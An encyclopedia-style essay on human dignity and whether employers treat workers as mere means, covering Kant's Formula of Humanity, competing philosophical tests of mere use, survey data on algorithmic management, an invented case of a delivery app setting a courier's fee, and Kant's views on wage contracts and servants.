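# Human dignity and the objection to treating workers as mere means of production

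## Persons, dignity and the use of people at work

Human dignity is the equal worth or standing of persons, which nobody may trade for a price. The idea appears in constitutions, church teaching and moral philosophy, for different reasons, and critics of employment have long appealed to it too. They argue that employers sometimes treat workers as mere means of production, like machines, materials and buildings, and that this violates workers' dignity however much it would increase output.

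Every employer uses workers to produce things. A bakery hires a baker only because it wants bread, and she uses the bakery to pay her rent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* mentions waiters who use customers to get tips, customers who use waiters to get a meal, and professors who use students to test their ideas. Few people think that anyone in these examples does wrong. So if some employers wrong some workers by the way they use them, the fact that they use them can't by itself be what makes it wrong.

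### Price and dignity

Something has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others owe it certain treatment. A forklift has no moral status, so someone who wrecks a hired one wrongs its owner and can settle the matter by paying for a replacement, whereas injuring the driver wrongs the driver. Philosophers disagree about which beings have moral status, with embryos and chimpanzees among the hard cases, but the disagreement doesn't extend to workers.

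Having dignity means more than being owed kindness for one's own sake. Many people believe they owe a dog that kindness and still see nothing wrong with buying one. On the view that has shaped most later discussion, which comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), persons are not the kind of thing that has a price at all. Kant writes that beings without reason have "only a relative value as means, and are therefore called things". Rational beings, he argues, are persons, and their nature marks them out as ends in themselves, which limits what anyone else may do with them.

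A few pages later (4:434–435 in the standard German edition), Kant puts the contrast in terms of exchange. As Kumar (2021) explains in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*, whatever has a price has an equivalent that could replace it without loss, and its worth depends on what people happen to want or need. Dignity is an inner worth that has no equivalent. Interpreters disagree about what gives people this worth. Candidates include the capacity to set one's own ends, the capacity for morality and the moral law itself.

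In the same passage, Kant remarks without complaint that skill and diligence in work have a market price. A wage puts a price on an hour of a baker's work, but not on the baker. The distinction is clearest when something goes wrong. If a shop's cashier resigns, the shop can hire an equally good one and lose nothing. If the cashier dies because the shop ignored a faulty heater, hiring another fills the vacancy but does not make up for the death. Employers may treat workers as replaceable in a role. The worry about dignity is that they will get used to this and come to treat the workers themselves as replaceable.

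### "Never merely as a means"

Kant also states the idea as a command, which philosophers call the Formula of Humanity. It requires each of us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means" (4:429).

The argument about work depends almost entirely on the word "merely". Kant allows us to use people as means, but not merely as means, which is also called "instrumentalisation". His phrase "at the same time" implies that we will use people as means and must also treat them as ends. Kant says little about what distinguishes mere use from ordinary use, and his successors have proposed rival tests, many of which involve the used person's consent in some way.

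The formula also covers more than use, because a person can avoid merely using others and still fail to treat them as ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of expressing contempt for someone you are not using at all. An office worker who sneers at the cleaners gains nothing from them by doing so, but on Kant's view still wrongs them. Some complaints about workplaces are probably of this kind, and insisting that someone must have been treated as a tool only confuses them.

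Three everyday cases help clarify what counts as using a person. A passenger who takes a bus across town uses the driver. A runner who enjoys the singing of a stranger she passes on her usual route benefits from him but doesn't use him, because she does nothing to him or with him for the sake of the song. An usher at a concert sees a small child about to fall through a balcony railing and shoves a spectator aside to reach the child. The usher does something to the spectator in pursuit of a goal, but it seems odd to say that she uses him, because he is in her way and she would have reached the child sooner if he had stayed at home.

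The usher's case led philosophers to add a condition. On the resulting account, one person uses another when she intentionally does something to or with him for some end, and also intends his presence or participation to contribute to that end. A passenger who boards a bus intends the driver's participation to contribute to her journey, whereas the spectator's presence is only a nuisance. The account implies that a person can be used for his own good, so a doctor who treats a patient to save his life uses the patient. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, found this implausible. But if the account is right, good pay and a pleasant canteen bear only on whether an employer's use of people is acceptable, not on whether the employer uses them.

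Two consequences for employment, one about dismissal and one about data, are less comfortable. A company that closes a loss-making branch wants its staff gone, and in that respect it resembles the usher more than the passenger. Dismissing them may still be cruel or unfair, but anyone who calls it "using" them has to explain what their participation was contributing at that moment. Often they can, for instance when the company dismisses a few people to frighten the rest into working faster. As for data, the Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether someone who uses information derived from a person, such as a record of social media activity, thereby uses the person. If so, a firm that feeds a log of its packers' movements into planning software is using them for their data as well as for their packing.

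### The surgeon and the five patients

The ban on mere use is a moral constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person even when crossing it would produce more good overall. The standard illustration is a surgeon with five patients who will die without transplants and one healthy patient who does not want to die but whose organs would save them all. If only the total good mattered, the surgeon should operate. Someone who judges only by results can reply that she should not, because people would stop going to hospital if the story got out. That may be true, but it makes the wrong depend on others finding out. Kantians say that the surgeon would wrong the patient even if nobody ever heard of it, because she would be treating him merely as a means.

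In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader proposes that dignity is a status, which calls for respect, rather than a value, which calls for people to bring about more of it. If dignity were simply a very large amount of value, no quantity of money could outweigh a person, as Kant wanted, but five persons could still outweigh one, and a surgeon could be justified in killing one patient to save five. Bader uses this point against scholars who speak of the "value" of humanity. He cites the American philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that if Kant had been thinking of a goal to promote, he would have written "So act as to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means". Kant's actual formula concerns how each agent herself treats people. Defenders of the other reading can answer that some values call for respect too. Bader replies that a value of that kind could no longer explain the duty to help others,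 which does require people to bring something about.

Kant seems to have thought the constraint against using a person merely as a means was absolute. Many who otherwise follow him disagree, usually because of a case with much higher stakes, in which someone could save a million people from a nuclear firestorm by using one person who has had no chance to refuse. They hold that there is always a strong moral reason against using a person merely as a means, but that it is sometimes outweighed by a stronger one. They do not agree on when it is outweighed.

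On either view, an employer can't answer the complaint just by showing that a practice raises output or lowers prices, just as correct arithmetic didn't justify what the surgeon did. Faster parcels matter far less than a million lives, so the cases that tempt people to give up an absolute ban rarely arise in a warehouse. But the wrongs at issue are also usually much smaller than killing, so on the milder view smaller benefits might outweigh them. If a firm misleads its packers about next month's rota, and the deception saves a very large number of customers a little money each, someone with the milder view has to weigh the deception against the savings, which Kant would refuse to do.

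### Workers and tools

The idea that a worker might simply be a tool is much older than the factory. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle divides tools into lifeless and living ones. For the pilot of a ship, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the lookout a living one. A slave is a living tool that somebody owns. The *Nicomachean Ethics* also calls a slave a living tool, and adds that a tool is a lifeless slave. If shuttles could weave by themselves, Aristotle says in the *Politics*, master craftsmen would not need assistants, nor masters slaves. He did not quite think of the slave as a means of production, however, because a shuttle makes cloth, whereas a household slave helps the master to live.

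Aristotle then concedes that a master can be friends with a slave as a human being, though not as a slave, because justice is possible between any human beings who can share in law and agreement. This means he accepts that calling a slave a "living tool" leaves out the slave's humanity, and that the slave can have claims as a human being. Kant's position amounts to saying that nobody may ever disregard a person's humanity.

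A lathe and the machinist who runs it both appear in the firm's accounts as costs, and a manager planning next month's output has to compare them. But the lathe has no plans that the firm could frustrate, and the firm can't deceive or threaten it. The owner may run it until it breaks if that is cheaper than maintaining it, and owes it no explanation. The machinist has children to collect at five and an opinion about the new shift pattern, and she can say no. The firm doesn't wrong her by entering her wages in the same column as the electricity bill. It begins to treat her as a means of production when it handles her in every respect as it would the lathe, so that her reasons matter to it only as far as they affect output.

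### Software that manages people

Most of the arguments above were developed with human masters and foremen in mind, but software now does some of the foreman's job. Algorithmic management is software that wholly or partly assigns, monitors, evaluates, pays or disciplines workers. It need not involve artificial intelligence. The term covers both a program that fills a shift rota by fixed rules and a system that scores the tone of a call-centre worker's voice.

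Algorithmic management is common when defined this broadly. The OECD's working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, which asked about fifteen uses, from allocating schedules to sanctioning poor performance. According to the accompanying policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one such tool. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, and the figure for Japan was 40 per cent. The brief attributes the high rates to the broad definition, which includes tools that only collect data about workers. Software that instructs or evaluates workers is less common. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of firms had software that instructs workers and 35 per cent had software that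 evaluates them.

In October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, one of the European Union's regular opinion polls, on small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms. EUbusiness reported in *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) that 42 per cent of the firms surveyed use AI or algorithmic management. That figure combines the two, so it includes a shop with a customer-service chatbot. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 36 per cent of the firms that use these tools monitor performance and productivity with them. That is about 15 per cent of all the firms surveyed.

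Surveys of workers give figures of a similar order of magnitude. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) that in 2024 a computer program monitored the performance of 19 per cent of employees in the EU, allocated the tasks of 18 per cent and determined the working hours of 10 per cent. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) describes a separate survey of more than 70,000 workers, in which 24 per cent had their schedules set automatically. Differences in the wording of the questions probably explain part of the large gap between 10 and 24 per cent.

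An AI manager is an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps of its own) that directs workers itself, whereas ordinary scoring software gives its results to a human manager, who then decides. The Eurobarometer's closest measure of AI managers is its finding that only 2 per cent of decisions are fully automated, while 90 per cent of firms say that people take the decisions. Firms reported this about themselves, and a supervisor who approves every recommendation without reading it would presumably count as a person deciding.

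### What to ask about a case

Anyone who claims that an employer treats its workers as mere tools has to say who is using whom and for what, why this use is wrong when a bakery's use of its baker is not, and what change would put it right. Saying who is using the workers is harder than it looks when the manager is an AI, because using someone involves intending that they contribute to an end, and the intention may belong to the company that installed the software.

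People tend to skip the last question, though it is often the most useful for identifying what the complaint was about. If higher pay would remove the wrong, the complaint was about pay. If the same order from a human supervisor would be just as bad, the software isn't the problem, and replacing it with a person wouldn't help the worker.

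## A false promise and the rival tests for using someone merely as a means

Kant's own example of using someone merely as a means is a fraudulent loan. A man who needs money asks for a loan and promises to pay it back, knowing that he never will. Kant explains in the *Groundwork* (4:429–430) that this is wrong because the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot "himself contain the end of this action".

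Hardly anyone thinks the borrower is innocent, but Kant doesn't say which part of his explanation matters most. He mentions the lender's agreement, the impossibility of that agreement, and the borrower's end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the modern debate about mere use grew out of this passage. Kant adds that the wrong is easier to see in attacks on people's freedom and property, so an explanation of the false promise ought to work for theft and mugging too.

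Philosophers argue about the resulting tests by trying them on cases where they already feel sure of the answer. A test is too narrow if a mugger passes it, and too broad if someone planning a surprise party fails it. Most of the tests state only a sufficient condition, so anyone who fails one is using another person merely as a means, but someone who passes it may still be doing so.

### Sharing the borrower's end

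Two people share an end if both are trying to bring it about, or have chosen to try. The borrower's ultimate purpose might be to help cure cancer, and the lender could share that. But the lender supposedly can't share the borrower's end of getting this money without repaying it.

Thomas Hill, an interpreter of Kant, has suggested that the impossibility is logical. A lender, unlike a giver, believes the money will be repaid, so someone who shared the aim of non-repayment wouldn't be making a loan. But very little is logically impossible. Suppose a mugger points a gun at a passer-by to get $100. The passer-by might, by coincidence, have been planning to give this very man $100 and have failed to recognise him. The two would then share an end, and the mugging would pass the test. Even a lender who expects repayment might secretly hope for a default, because he would enjoy seeing the borrower's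 reputation ruined. Lina Papadaki, another Kant scholar, replies that a real lender must want repayment as well as expect it. She may be right about loans, but her reply doesn't resolve the mugging case.

Christine Korsgaard argues instead that the lender can't share the end because the borrower's conduct prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. He thinks he is deciding whether to make a loan, but the borrower has hidden from him that the money won't be repaid.

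The counterexample to this version involves some young men on their first hike in the Rocky Mountains. In the late afternoon they are high up, with no water and no idea of the way down. They spot a man who parked in the same area as they did and, out of embarrassment, follow him without letting him notice. They are using his knowledge of the terrain and have prevented him from choosing whether to help them, so they fail Korsgaard's test. Yet it seems harsh to say they wronged him. Papadaki would add a condition, that the person must have a right to make the choice. The man presumably has no right to know who is walking behind him, so the young men pass. But with this condition, nobody can apply the test without first knowing what rights people have, and many people wanted the Formula of Humanity to help settle that.

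The most elaborate version uses a principle of rationality that Kant states earlier in the *Groundwork*. Anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means within their power, or give up the end. A woman violates this principle if she is set on buying a house now but also decides to give her niece the money she needs for the deposit. Similarly, a lender who needs his money back to pay his rent would be irrational to will that it never be returned.

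The test concerns the user's "proximate" end, which is what the user aims to bring about directly by using the other person. The other person can't share that end if achieving it would defeat something she is pursuing and would be unwilling to give up, even knowing the likely effects. The transplant surgeon fails this test because her healthy patient wants, say, to attend his daughter's wedding and would not give that up even to save other people.

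Kerstein (2009), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, uses the finalists in a tennis tournament to show that the test also condemns fair competition. Each player needs the other to take part in order to win the title, but neither can will the other's victory without willing her own defeat, and neither would give up on winning. Under the test, each therefore uses the other merely as a means, even if both follow every rule.

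Formosa, in *Dignity and Respect*, thinks this objection picks out the wrong end. Two chess players want opposite results, but they share the end they need to share, which is to play chess together under rules they both understand. The lender and the false promiser don't share an end of this kind. The lender thinks he is in an exchange where people keep promises, and he has agreed to those terms, but the borrower isn't following them.

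Formosa's repair is particularly useful for thinking about work. Employers and workers often want opposite things, such as a lower or a higher wage, and it would be absurd if that alone made every employer a wrongdoer. They can still agree on the terms of their dealings. But a test of agreed terms is a test of consent, as Formosa acknowledges when he takes Kant's remarks about agreeing and about containing the end to express a single criterion.

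### Whether the other person could have refused

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, proposed the best-known test of possible consent. One person uses another merely as a means if the other cannot consent to the use, and someone can consent only if she could have prevented the use by refusing. Deception and coercion both take this power away. If a repairman lies to a customer about what is wrong with her refrigerator, she can't refuse to be deceived, because she doesn't know he is lying. A mugger's victim knows what is happening, but refusing won't stop the mugger from taking her wallet.

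O'Neill's own wording is slightly looser, since she writes of being able to "avert or modify" an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* explain why "modify" is a problem. A victim who talks the mugger down to half her money has modified the robbery, but hardly anyone would say she was free to refuse it.

A jogger collapses in a park, and a passer-by gives her cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). She is unconscious and can neither agree nor refuse, so if the passer-by is using her, he fails a test that requires her to be able to consent, which is absurd. The natural amendment, blaming only people who themselves made the other person unable to consent, is too lenient. Suppose one man drugs a woman, and another man, who had nothing to do with the drug, finds her and assaults her. The second man passes the amended test, although he is plainly using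 her merely as a means.

The amended test is also too broad. To keep your wife's birthday party secret, you lie to her sister about where you will be that afternoon. The sister can't keep a secret, so asking for her consent would spoil the plan. You have used her to calm your wife's suspicions and made it impossible for her to refuse. In Derek Parfit's higher-stakes example, you lie to an innocent witness so that she will repeat the lie to a criminal named Brown, who will kill her unless he believes it. She couldn't repeat it convincingly if she knew it was false. Many people find it implausible that you have used her merely as a means.

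Neither woman could consent to the deception, but both could share its purpose. The sister doesn't object to a surprise party, and the witness certainly wants Brown to believe the lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be why the cases seem innocent. If so, one could require both conditions, so that mere use occurs only where the other person could neither refuse nor share the proximate end. This combined test sorts the cases well. The jogger, the lone hiker and the tennis players are not merely used, because the jogger presumably wants to live, the hiker can share the aim of getting everyone down safely, and the tennis players could have declined to play. The false promiser, the mugger and the surgeon still fail the test.

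Self-defence remains a problem. When two muggers attack a man, he may shove one into the other to get away. The mugger he shoves can't stop this by objecting and doesn't share the man's aim. Formosa answers that the attackers chose violence as the terms of the encounter, and their victim acts on those terms. This sounds right, but it means whether someone can complain of being used merely as a means depends partly on what they did beforehand.

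### Whether the other person agreed

Robert Nozick and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggest a simpler test: people use someone merely as a means if they use her without her consent. On this view she must have actually agreed, and it isn't enough that she could have refused.

One standard objection uses a deliberately trivial example. G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher, imagines someone who moves so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses him without asking, but surely does nothing wrong. In another objection, an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room with severe injuries. The physician judges that only an experimental technique for preventing blood loss can save him, and she includes him in her study of it. He hasn't consented, but few people would accuse her of using him merely as a means.

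The simple test is also too narrow. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, imagines a genocidal dictator who uses members of the group she is exterminating in dangerous medical experiments. One of them believes so firmly in the benefits to humanity that he genuinely consents. The dictator laughs when she hears this, because she would have used him anyway. It would be odd if his convictions made her treatment of him any better than her treatment of the others.

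By Kleingeld's own definition, one person uses another merely as a means if and only if she uses him for her ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his consent. By consent, Kleingeld means his genuine and actual agreement to serve this end in this particular way. Because the condition must be a matter of moral principle, the dictator would still be using her victims merely as means even if she chose only willing ones because it amused her or because they gave less trouble.

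A person's consent is genuine only if he is competent to give it and it doesn't result from deceit, misinformation, misunderstanding or manipulation. He has to know what end he will serve, how the other person plans to use him and what this will require of him. Kleingeld compares the rule to informed consent in medical research, where researchers have to explain the study and leave out anyone who says no, rather than just hope that their subjects are willing.

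She also argues that this is what Kant meant. Students' notes from lectures he gave while writing the *Groundwork* record him saying of a servant hired by contract, "He must also will it." She thinks translators of the *Groundwork* have confused matters by writing "treat" where Kant wrote "use". A man who ignores a drowning stranger, for example, treats her badly without using her.

*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* attacks all consent readings on linguistic grounds. Translators render Kant's verb *einstimmen* as "agree" or "consent," and the paper lists twenty passages where he uses it or a related word. In most of them "consent" would be strained or make no sense, as when he writes of an opinion's *Einstimmung* with the moral law. The paper proposes "align" or "attune" instead. It also maintains that Kant never derives duties from a consent condition in the *Metaphysics of Morals*,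 his fullest treatment of duties, whereas Kleingeld cites that book's passages on contracts as some of her best evidence. Her case doesn't depend on one verb, so the linguistic point weakens it without refuting it. Someone who wants a workable test rather than Kant's exact opinion can also accept that Kant meant something else and still use a consent test.

Kleingeld first handled the case of the unconscious jogger by denying that a rescuer who simply wants to save her uses her at all. This is open to doubt, since on the account that says a doctor uses a patient when saving his life, the rescuer uses the jogger too. *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld 2024) offers a better answer. People who collapse in parks generally want to live, so a rescuer may presume that they consent, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The emergency physician may likewise presume that her patient consents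 to treatment. She may not presume that he consents to being in the study, so she should ask him when he wakes and remove his data if he refuses. Kleingeld needs to claim only that the physician keeps the patient's agreement as a condition wherever she can, not that he agreed to everything. Perhaps the person in Cohen's example could also presume consent, since few people mind casting a shadow.

A vain man roams the parks looking for collapsed joggers because he wants fame as a lifesaver, and he would leave them to die if saving them wouldn't make him famous. Kleingeld concludes that he uses the jogger he saves merely as a means, but that he is right to resuscitate her. She separates the outward act from the reasoning behind it, as Kant does when he describes a shopkeeper who charges children a fair price only because it is good for business. A person can therefore do the right thing while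 reasoning about someone as if she were a tool. But some acts, such as taking a person's organs without consent, can't be done without using someone merely as a means, and those are always wrong.

### Attitudes, reasons and duties

If the reasoning is what matters, a test could look at attitude alone. On Parfit's "rough definition", we use someone merely as a means if we use him and regard him as a mere tool, ignoring his well-being and moral claims and being ready to treat him in whatever way best serves our aims. The American philosopher Robert Audi similarly holds that mere use involves acting toward a person for purely instrumental reasons, caring only about the action's usefulness, and being disposed not to start caring about anything else in it.

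Parfit himself describes a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee and would treat her in any way that suited him, but today it suits him to pay and leave. By the definition, he uses her merely as a means, yet it is hard to say what he has done wrong. Parfit concludes, against Kant, that using someone merely as a means isn't always wrong.

The false promise itself is a more serious problem for the attitude tests. Imagine a swindler who wouldn't murder the lender's family, and who wouldn't cheat the lender if it was likely to bankrupt him. He doesn't regard the lender as a mere tool, so he passes both tests even though he makes the kind of false promise Kant used as his example. Parfit has a stronger principle that might help, under which it is also wrong to come close to using someone merely as a means by giving too little weight to their well-being or moral claims.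 The swindler surely does that. But judging what is "too little" requires a view about how much weight the lender is owed, so describing the swindler's attitude is no longer enough to decide whether he violates the principle.

Parfit also proposes that someone who uses another person doesn't use him merely as a means if she tries to treat him only in ways to which he could rationally consent, and succeeds. He could rationally consent if, knowing the facts and having the power to decide, he would have sufficient reasons to agree. Those reasons can include the good of strangers. The surgeon's healthy patient might therefore have sufficient reasons to die for the other five, even though he also has sufficient reasons to refuse. The surgeon might then pass this test even while the patient is begging for his life. Most Kantians consider this enough reason to reject the proposal, and Kleingeld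 adds that Kant nowhere permits killing or stealing on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed to it.

Melissa Fahmy, a Kant scholar, defines the wrong explicitly in terms of duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and this use violates a duty that X owes to Y. The gangster who pays for his coffee doesn't use the barista merely as a means, because he owes her the price and civil behaviour and gives her both. The scrupulous swindler does use the lender merely as a means, because he owes the lender the truth and doesn't tell it. People who use someone's shade, or follow him quietly down a mountain, violate no obvious duty to him.

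On Fahmy's definition, a person has to know what is wrong with an act before she can call it mere use, yet the Formula of Humanity was supposed to show which acts are wrong. The definition isn't strictly circular, since the duties could come from elsewhere, such as the command to treat people as ends. Fahmy compares mere use to wrongful coercion, which nobody can identify without knowing what the two parties owe each other. This is a fair defence, but the definition is still not much help in employment disputes, where the two sides usually disagree about what the employer owes.

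### Why agreement may not be enough

In 1984, Nancy Davis described a mother of modest means who can't afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave. She understands what he wants and why. He doesn't threaten to make her worse off than she was before she met him, so on a common definition of coercion he doesn't coerce her. She could refuse, but she agrees. If voluntary, informed consent were always enough, he wouldn't be using her merely as a means.

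Formosa holds that nobody can rationally consent to becoming a slave, because doing so expresses contempt for one's own dignity. On his view, then, the mother's agreement gives the rich man no permission. His theory makes two other exceptions to the rule that consent must be actual. People who can't consent, like the jogger, don't have to, and police may arrest a criminal who objects. Kleingeld reaches the same conclusion about the mother for a different reason. A master, as such, intends to use his slave whether or not she agrees from day to day. If he made each use conditional on her consent, she would no longer be his slave.

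Both answers depend on the word "slave". Suppose the rich man instead hires the mother as a servant, on miserable terms, and leaves her free to quit at any time. He now has her continuing consent, and he may even respect it on principle. Anything still wrong must come from her poverty or from the terms. In her 2024 reply to critics, Kleingeld considers sweatshops and people who sell overpriced water to the desperate, and she argues that consent under such pressure isn't genuine. Sweatshop owners know that their workers have no viable alternative, and they set wages low because of it. She grants that this is debatable. One difficulty is that most people work because they need the money, which raises the question whether wage labour as such fails the test.

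Consent raises doubts even where nobody is poor. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* points to servile people, who may willingly let others use them as mere tools. Kant condemned servility as a failure of self-respect, so he must have thought that people can agree to such treatment and that their agreement doesn't make it acceptable. The paper concludes that consent can help explain why an act is mere use, but no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will replace judgement about the act, including the culture and intentions behind it.

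### Looking at the user or at the person used

The tests also differ in whether they concern the person being used or the user. Suppose a passenger asks a taxi driver to take her to the airport, not knowing that someone has hypnotised him so that he can't refuse any request. She uses him merely as a means if the test is only whether he could have refused. But if the test is the policy on which she acts, she has done nothing wrong, provided she would have looked for another taxi had he said no. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* observes that O'Neill and Korsgaard meant their tests to apply to the user, so the hypnotised driver is no objection to them.

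In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a salesman believes that his company is hiding its latest sales leads from him. He threatens to reveal a fact about the office manager's private life unless she gives him the leads. But everyone in the office already knows this fact, and company policy entitles him to the leads. She thinks the threat is a bad joke and hands them over. Her consent is voluntary and informed, but he has every reason to think that he has coerced her. Some philosophers say that he wrongs her without harming her, and others say that he merely reveals a bad character.

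Kleingeld sides firmly with those who focus on the user. If a medical researcher takes care to obtain a test subject's consent, but the subject's identical twin tricks her by signing instead, Kleingeld thinks the researcher has done nothing wrong. A careless colleague who uses people without asking does wrong even if, through some mix-up, they had in fact agreed. But an honest mistake doesn't always excuse the user. A man who believes that a woman consents to sex, when he should have known from her visible discomfort that she doesn't, is responsible for his false belief.

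The choice of test matters in practice because workers can usually find out what their terms are and whether they could turn them down, but they rarely see the reasoning of whoever set those terms. A complaint based on the user's principles may therefore be correct but very hard to prove.

### A courier paid 4.10 euros

In an invented case, a delivery company, not its software, is using a courier. The company's app offers her 4.10 euros to take a parcel across town, and she accepts. She doesn't know that the app has estimated the lowest amount she is likely to take, based on several months of offers she accepted and declined, or that it pays other couriers 5.00 euros for the same trip. Nobody has told her anything false. If she makes twenty such trips a day, the difference costs her 18 euros a day.

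In one variation of the case, the company explains the rule to all its couriers, but this courier has no other work available and needs the money for rent. In another, the company publishes the rule, and the couriers, who could earn a living elsewhere, bargain over it. They accept individual fees in return for pay while they wait for orders, and this courier votes for the deal.

| Test | Secret rule | Open rule, no other work | Open rule after bargaining |
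|---|---|---|---|
| End-sharing, logical | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| End-sharing, Korsgaard | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| End-sharing, practical irrationality | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shared terms, Formosa | Fails | Unclear | Passes |
| Possible consent, O'Neill | Fails | Passes, unless need counts as coercion | Passes |
| Actual consent, Nozick and Scanlon | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Actual consent on principle, Kleingeld | Fails | Fails | Passes if the company would stop without agreement, on principle |
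| Attitude, Parfit and Audi | Depends on the managers | Depends on the managers | Depends on the managers |
| Rational consent, Parfit | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Duty, Fahmy | Fails if the company owes her candour | Fails if it owes her a fairer fee | Probably passes |

Some of these tests do not help with this case. The company passes the logical test in all three versions because nothing in the concept of accepting a job requires a courier to believe that she earns as much as the others. It fails the practical-irrationality test in all three because it wants to pay her less and she wants to earn more, a conflict that exists between nearly every buyer and seller. It easily passes Parfit's rational-consent test because 4.10 euros is worth having if the alternative is no deliveries. The managers' attitudes could also be the same in all three versions. If they would send her out on icy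 roads whenever it was profitable, they fail the attitude tests however civilly they bargained with her.

Secrecy accounts for most of the failures in the original case, though not all secrecy is wrong. Market traders don't reveal the lowest price they would accept, and Kleingeld's list of what a consenting person must know doesn't include the other side's best offer. But the courier doesn't know that the company is using her own past choices to set her fee. She can't avoid contributing to the estimate by refusing a delivery, because the company uses her refusals to calculate it. The objection therefore relies partly on the disputed idea that using information about a person is a way of using the person. Anyone who rejects that idea will see only a courier who agreed to carry a parcel for 4.10 euros and knew what that involved. Her remaining complaint would be about unequal pay, which the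 company could settle by paying her 5.00 euros and keeping the estimate secret. For someone who accepts the idea, a secret rise would return her 18 euros a day but leave the wrong in place. The company would have to tell her about the rule and then let her decide.

Once the rule is open, the no-work variation divides those who ask only whether the courier could refuse from those who also ask what she would lose by refusing. The company's estimate does more harm here than an ordinary low wage would. Her figure is low because she can't afford to turn work down, so the app finds couriers who are in trouble and pays them less because of it. That is close to what Kleingeld objects to in sweatshops. Explaining the rule more clearly wouldn't help this courier, but a minimum fee or the same fee for everyone would, even if she remained just as poor and dependent on the job.

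Bargaining removes nearly all the complaints from the courier's side, but Kleingeld's condition still leaves one possible complaint about the company. If it bargained only because it feared a strike, and would return to the secret rule as soon as the couriers lost their bargaining power, it isn't making its use of them conditional on their agreement as a matter of principle. It is still using them merely as means, although its outward conduct may now be acceptable. The couriers might never notice unless other work became scarce.

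## The wage contract, from Kant's servants to Kantian socialism

Most employees depend on their wages, though less acutely than a courier who can't afford to turn down a delivery. They would run short of money within months if they stopped working, and to earn it they spend much of the day following someone else's orders. Since the nineteenth century, critics of capitalism have argued that this arrangement turns workers into mere means, even when the pay is good and the boss is polite. Many of them quote Kant, although he thought people could sell their labour within limits.

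### What a person may sell

In *The Science of Right* (1797), also known as the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant lists hired labour among the ordinary contracts, next to the renting of things. The book is the half of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that deals with what people may compel one another to do. By Kant's definition, a hired worker consents to "the use of my powers by another for a certain price".

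For Kant, the parties' motives don't affect whether a contract is valid. When someone buys goods, he remarks, what matters legally is whether the deal is compatible with the freedom of both sides, not whether the buyer makes a profit. An employer who privately regards his staff as tools can therefore still have a valid contract with them. But Kant does include a version of the Formula of Humanity, addressed to the person who might be used: "Do not make thyself a mere means for the use of others."

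A contract into slavery would break this rule, and Kant considers it void. Only persons can have duties, including the duty to keep a contract. Someone who gave up her whole freedom for another's benefit would legally cease to be a person, and so would have no duty to keep the contract.

The argument covers only a total surrender, but Kant also rejects a contract in which a man agrees to do permissible work for board and wages with no limit on the amount of work. Kant calls it an illusion that such a man is a servant and not a slave. A master who may use a servant's powers at will can use them up, as masters on the sugar islands did with enslaved Africans, whom they drove to despair and death. A person can therefore contract only for work that is "defined both in quality and quantity".

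This limit does not depend on the wage. On Kant's view, a live-in carer whose contract obliges her to do whatever the family wants at any hour has accepted terms that nobody can validly accept, even if her salary is excellent. A badly paid day labourer's contract is within the limit if it fixes the task and the hours.

Kant's rules for household servants fit together badly. He says a servant belongs to the master almost as a thing would, so if she runs away, the master may fetch her back before anyone has looked into why she left. Yet he doesn't own her. He may use her but not abuse her, she has a say in what counts as abuse, and the contract can't be for life. A maid whose master beats her may therefore judge that he has abused her, but he may still drag her home in the meantime. *Who is the caregiver in Kant's theory of labour* (2025) extends the problem to all dependent workers in Kant's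 account, finding an echo of the servant's subjection in their temporary contracts.

### Workers without a vote

Kant also denied most workers the vote. He divided citizens into active ones, who could take part in making laws, and passive ones, who could not. The passive group included apprentices, private servants, all women, and anyone else who depended on a private person's arrangements for a living. He drew some very fine distinctions, counting a European smith who sells finished goods as an active citizen but not a smith in India who carries his hammer and bellows to his customers' houses. He also counted schoolmasters as active citizens but excluded private tutors.

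Kant insisted that passive citizens keep their freedom and equality as human beings. He held that the laws must respect both and leave passive citizens some way of becoming active ones, though he didn't explain how a woman could do so.

All this is hard to reconcile with equal dignity. According to Kant, everyone is born with a right not to be bound by others to more than he can bind them to in return, which makes him his own master. But the woodcutter must obey laws that his employer helps to make and he does not. Gilabert, in *Kantian Dignity and Marxian Socialism* (2017), thinks Kant drew the wrong conclusion from his own premise. If people need property to be their own masters, a state that takes their equality seriously should spread property, or control over it, more widely rather than deny the vote to people who have none. Kant himself admitted in an earlier essay that it was "somewhat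 difficult to determine" who counts as his own master.

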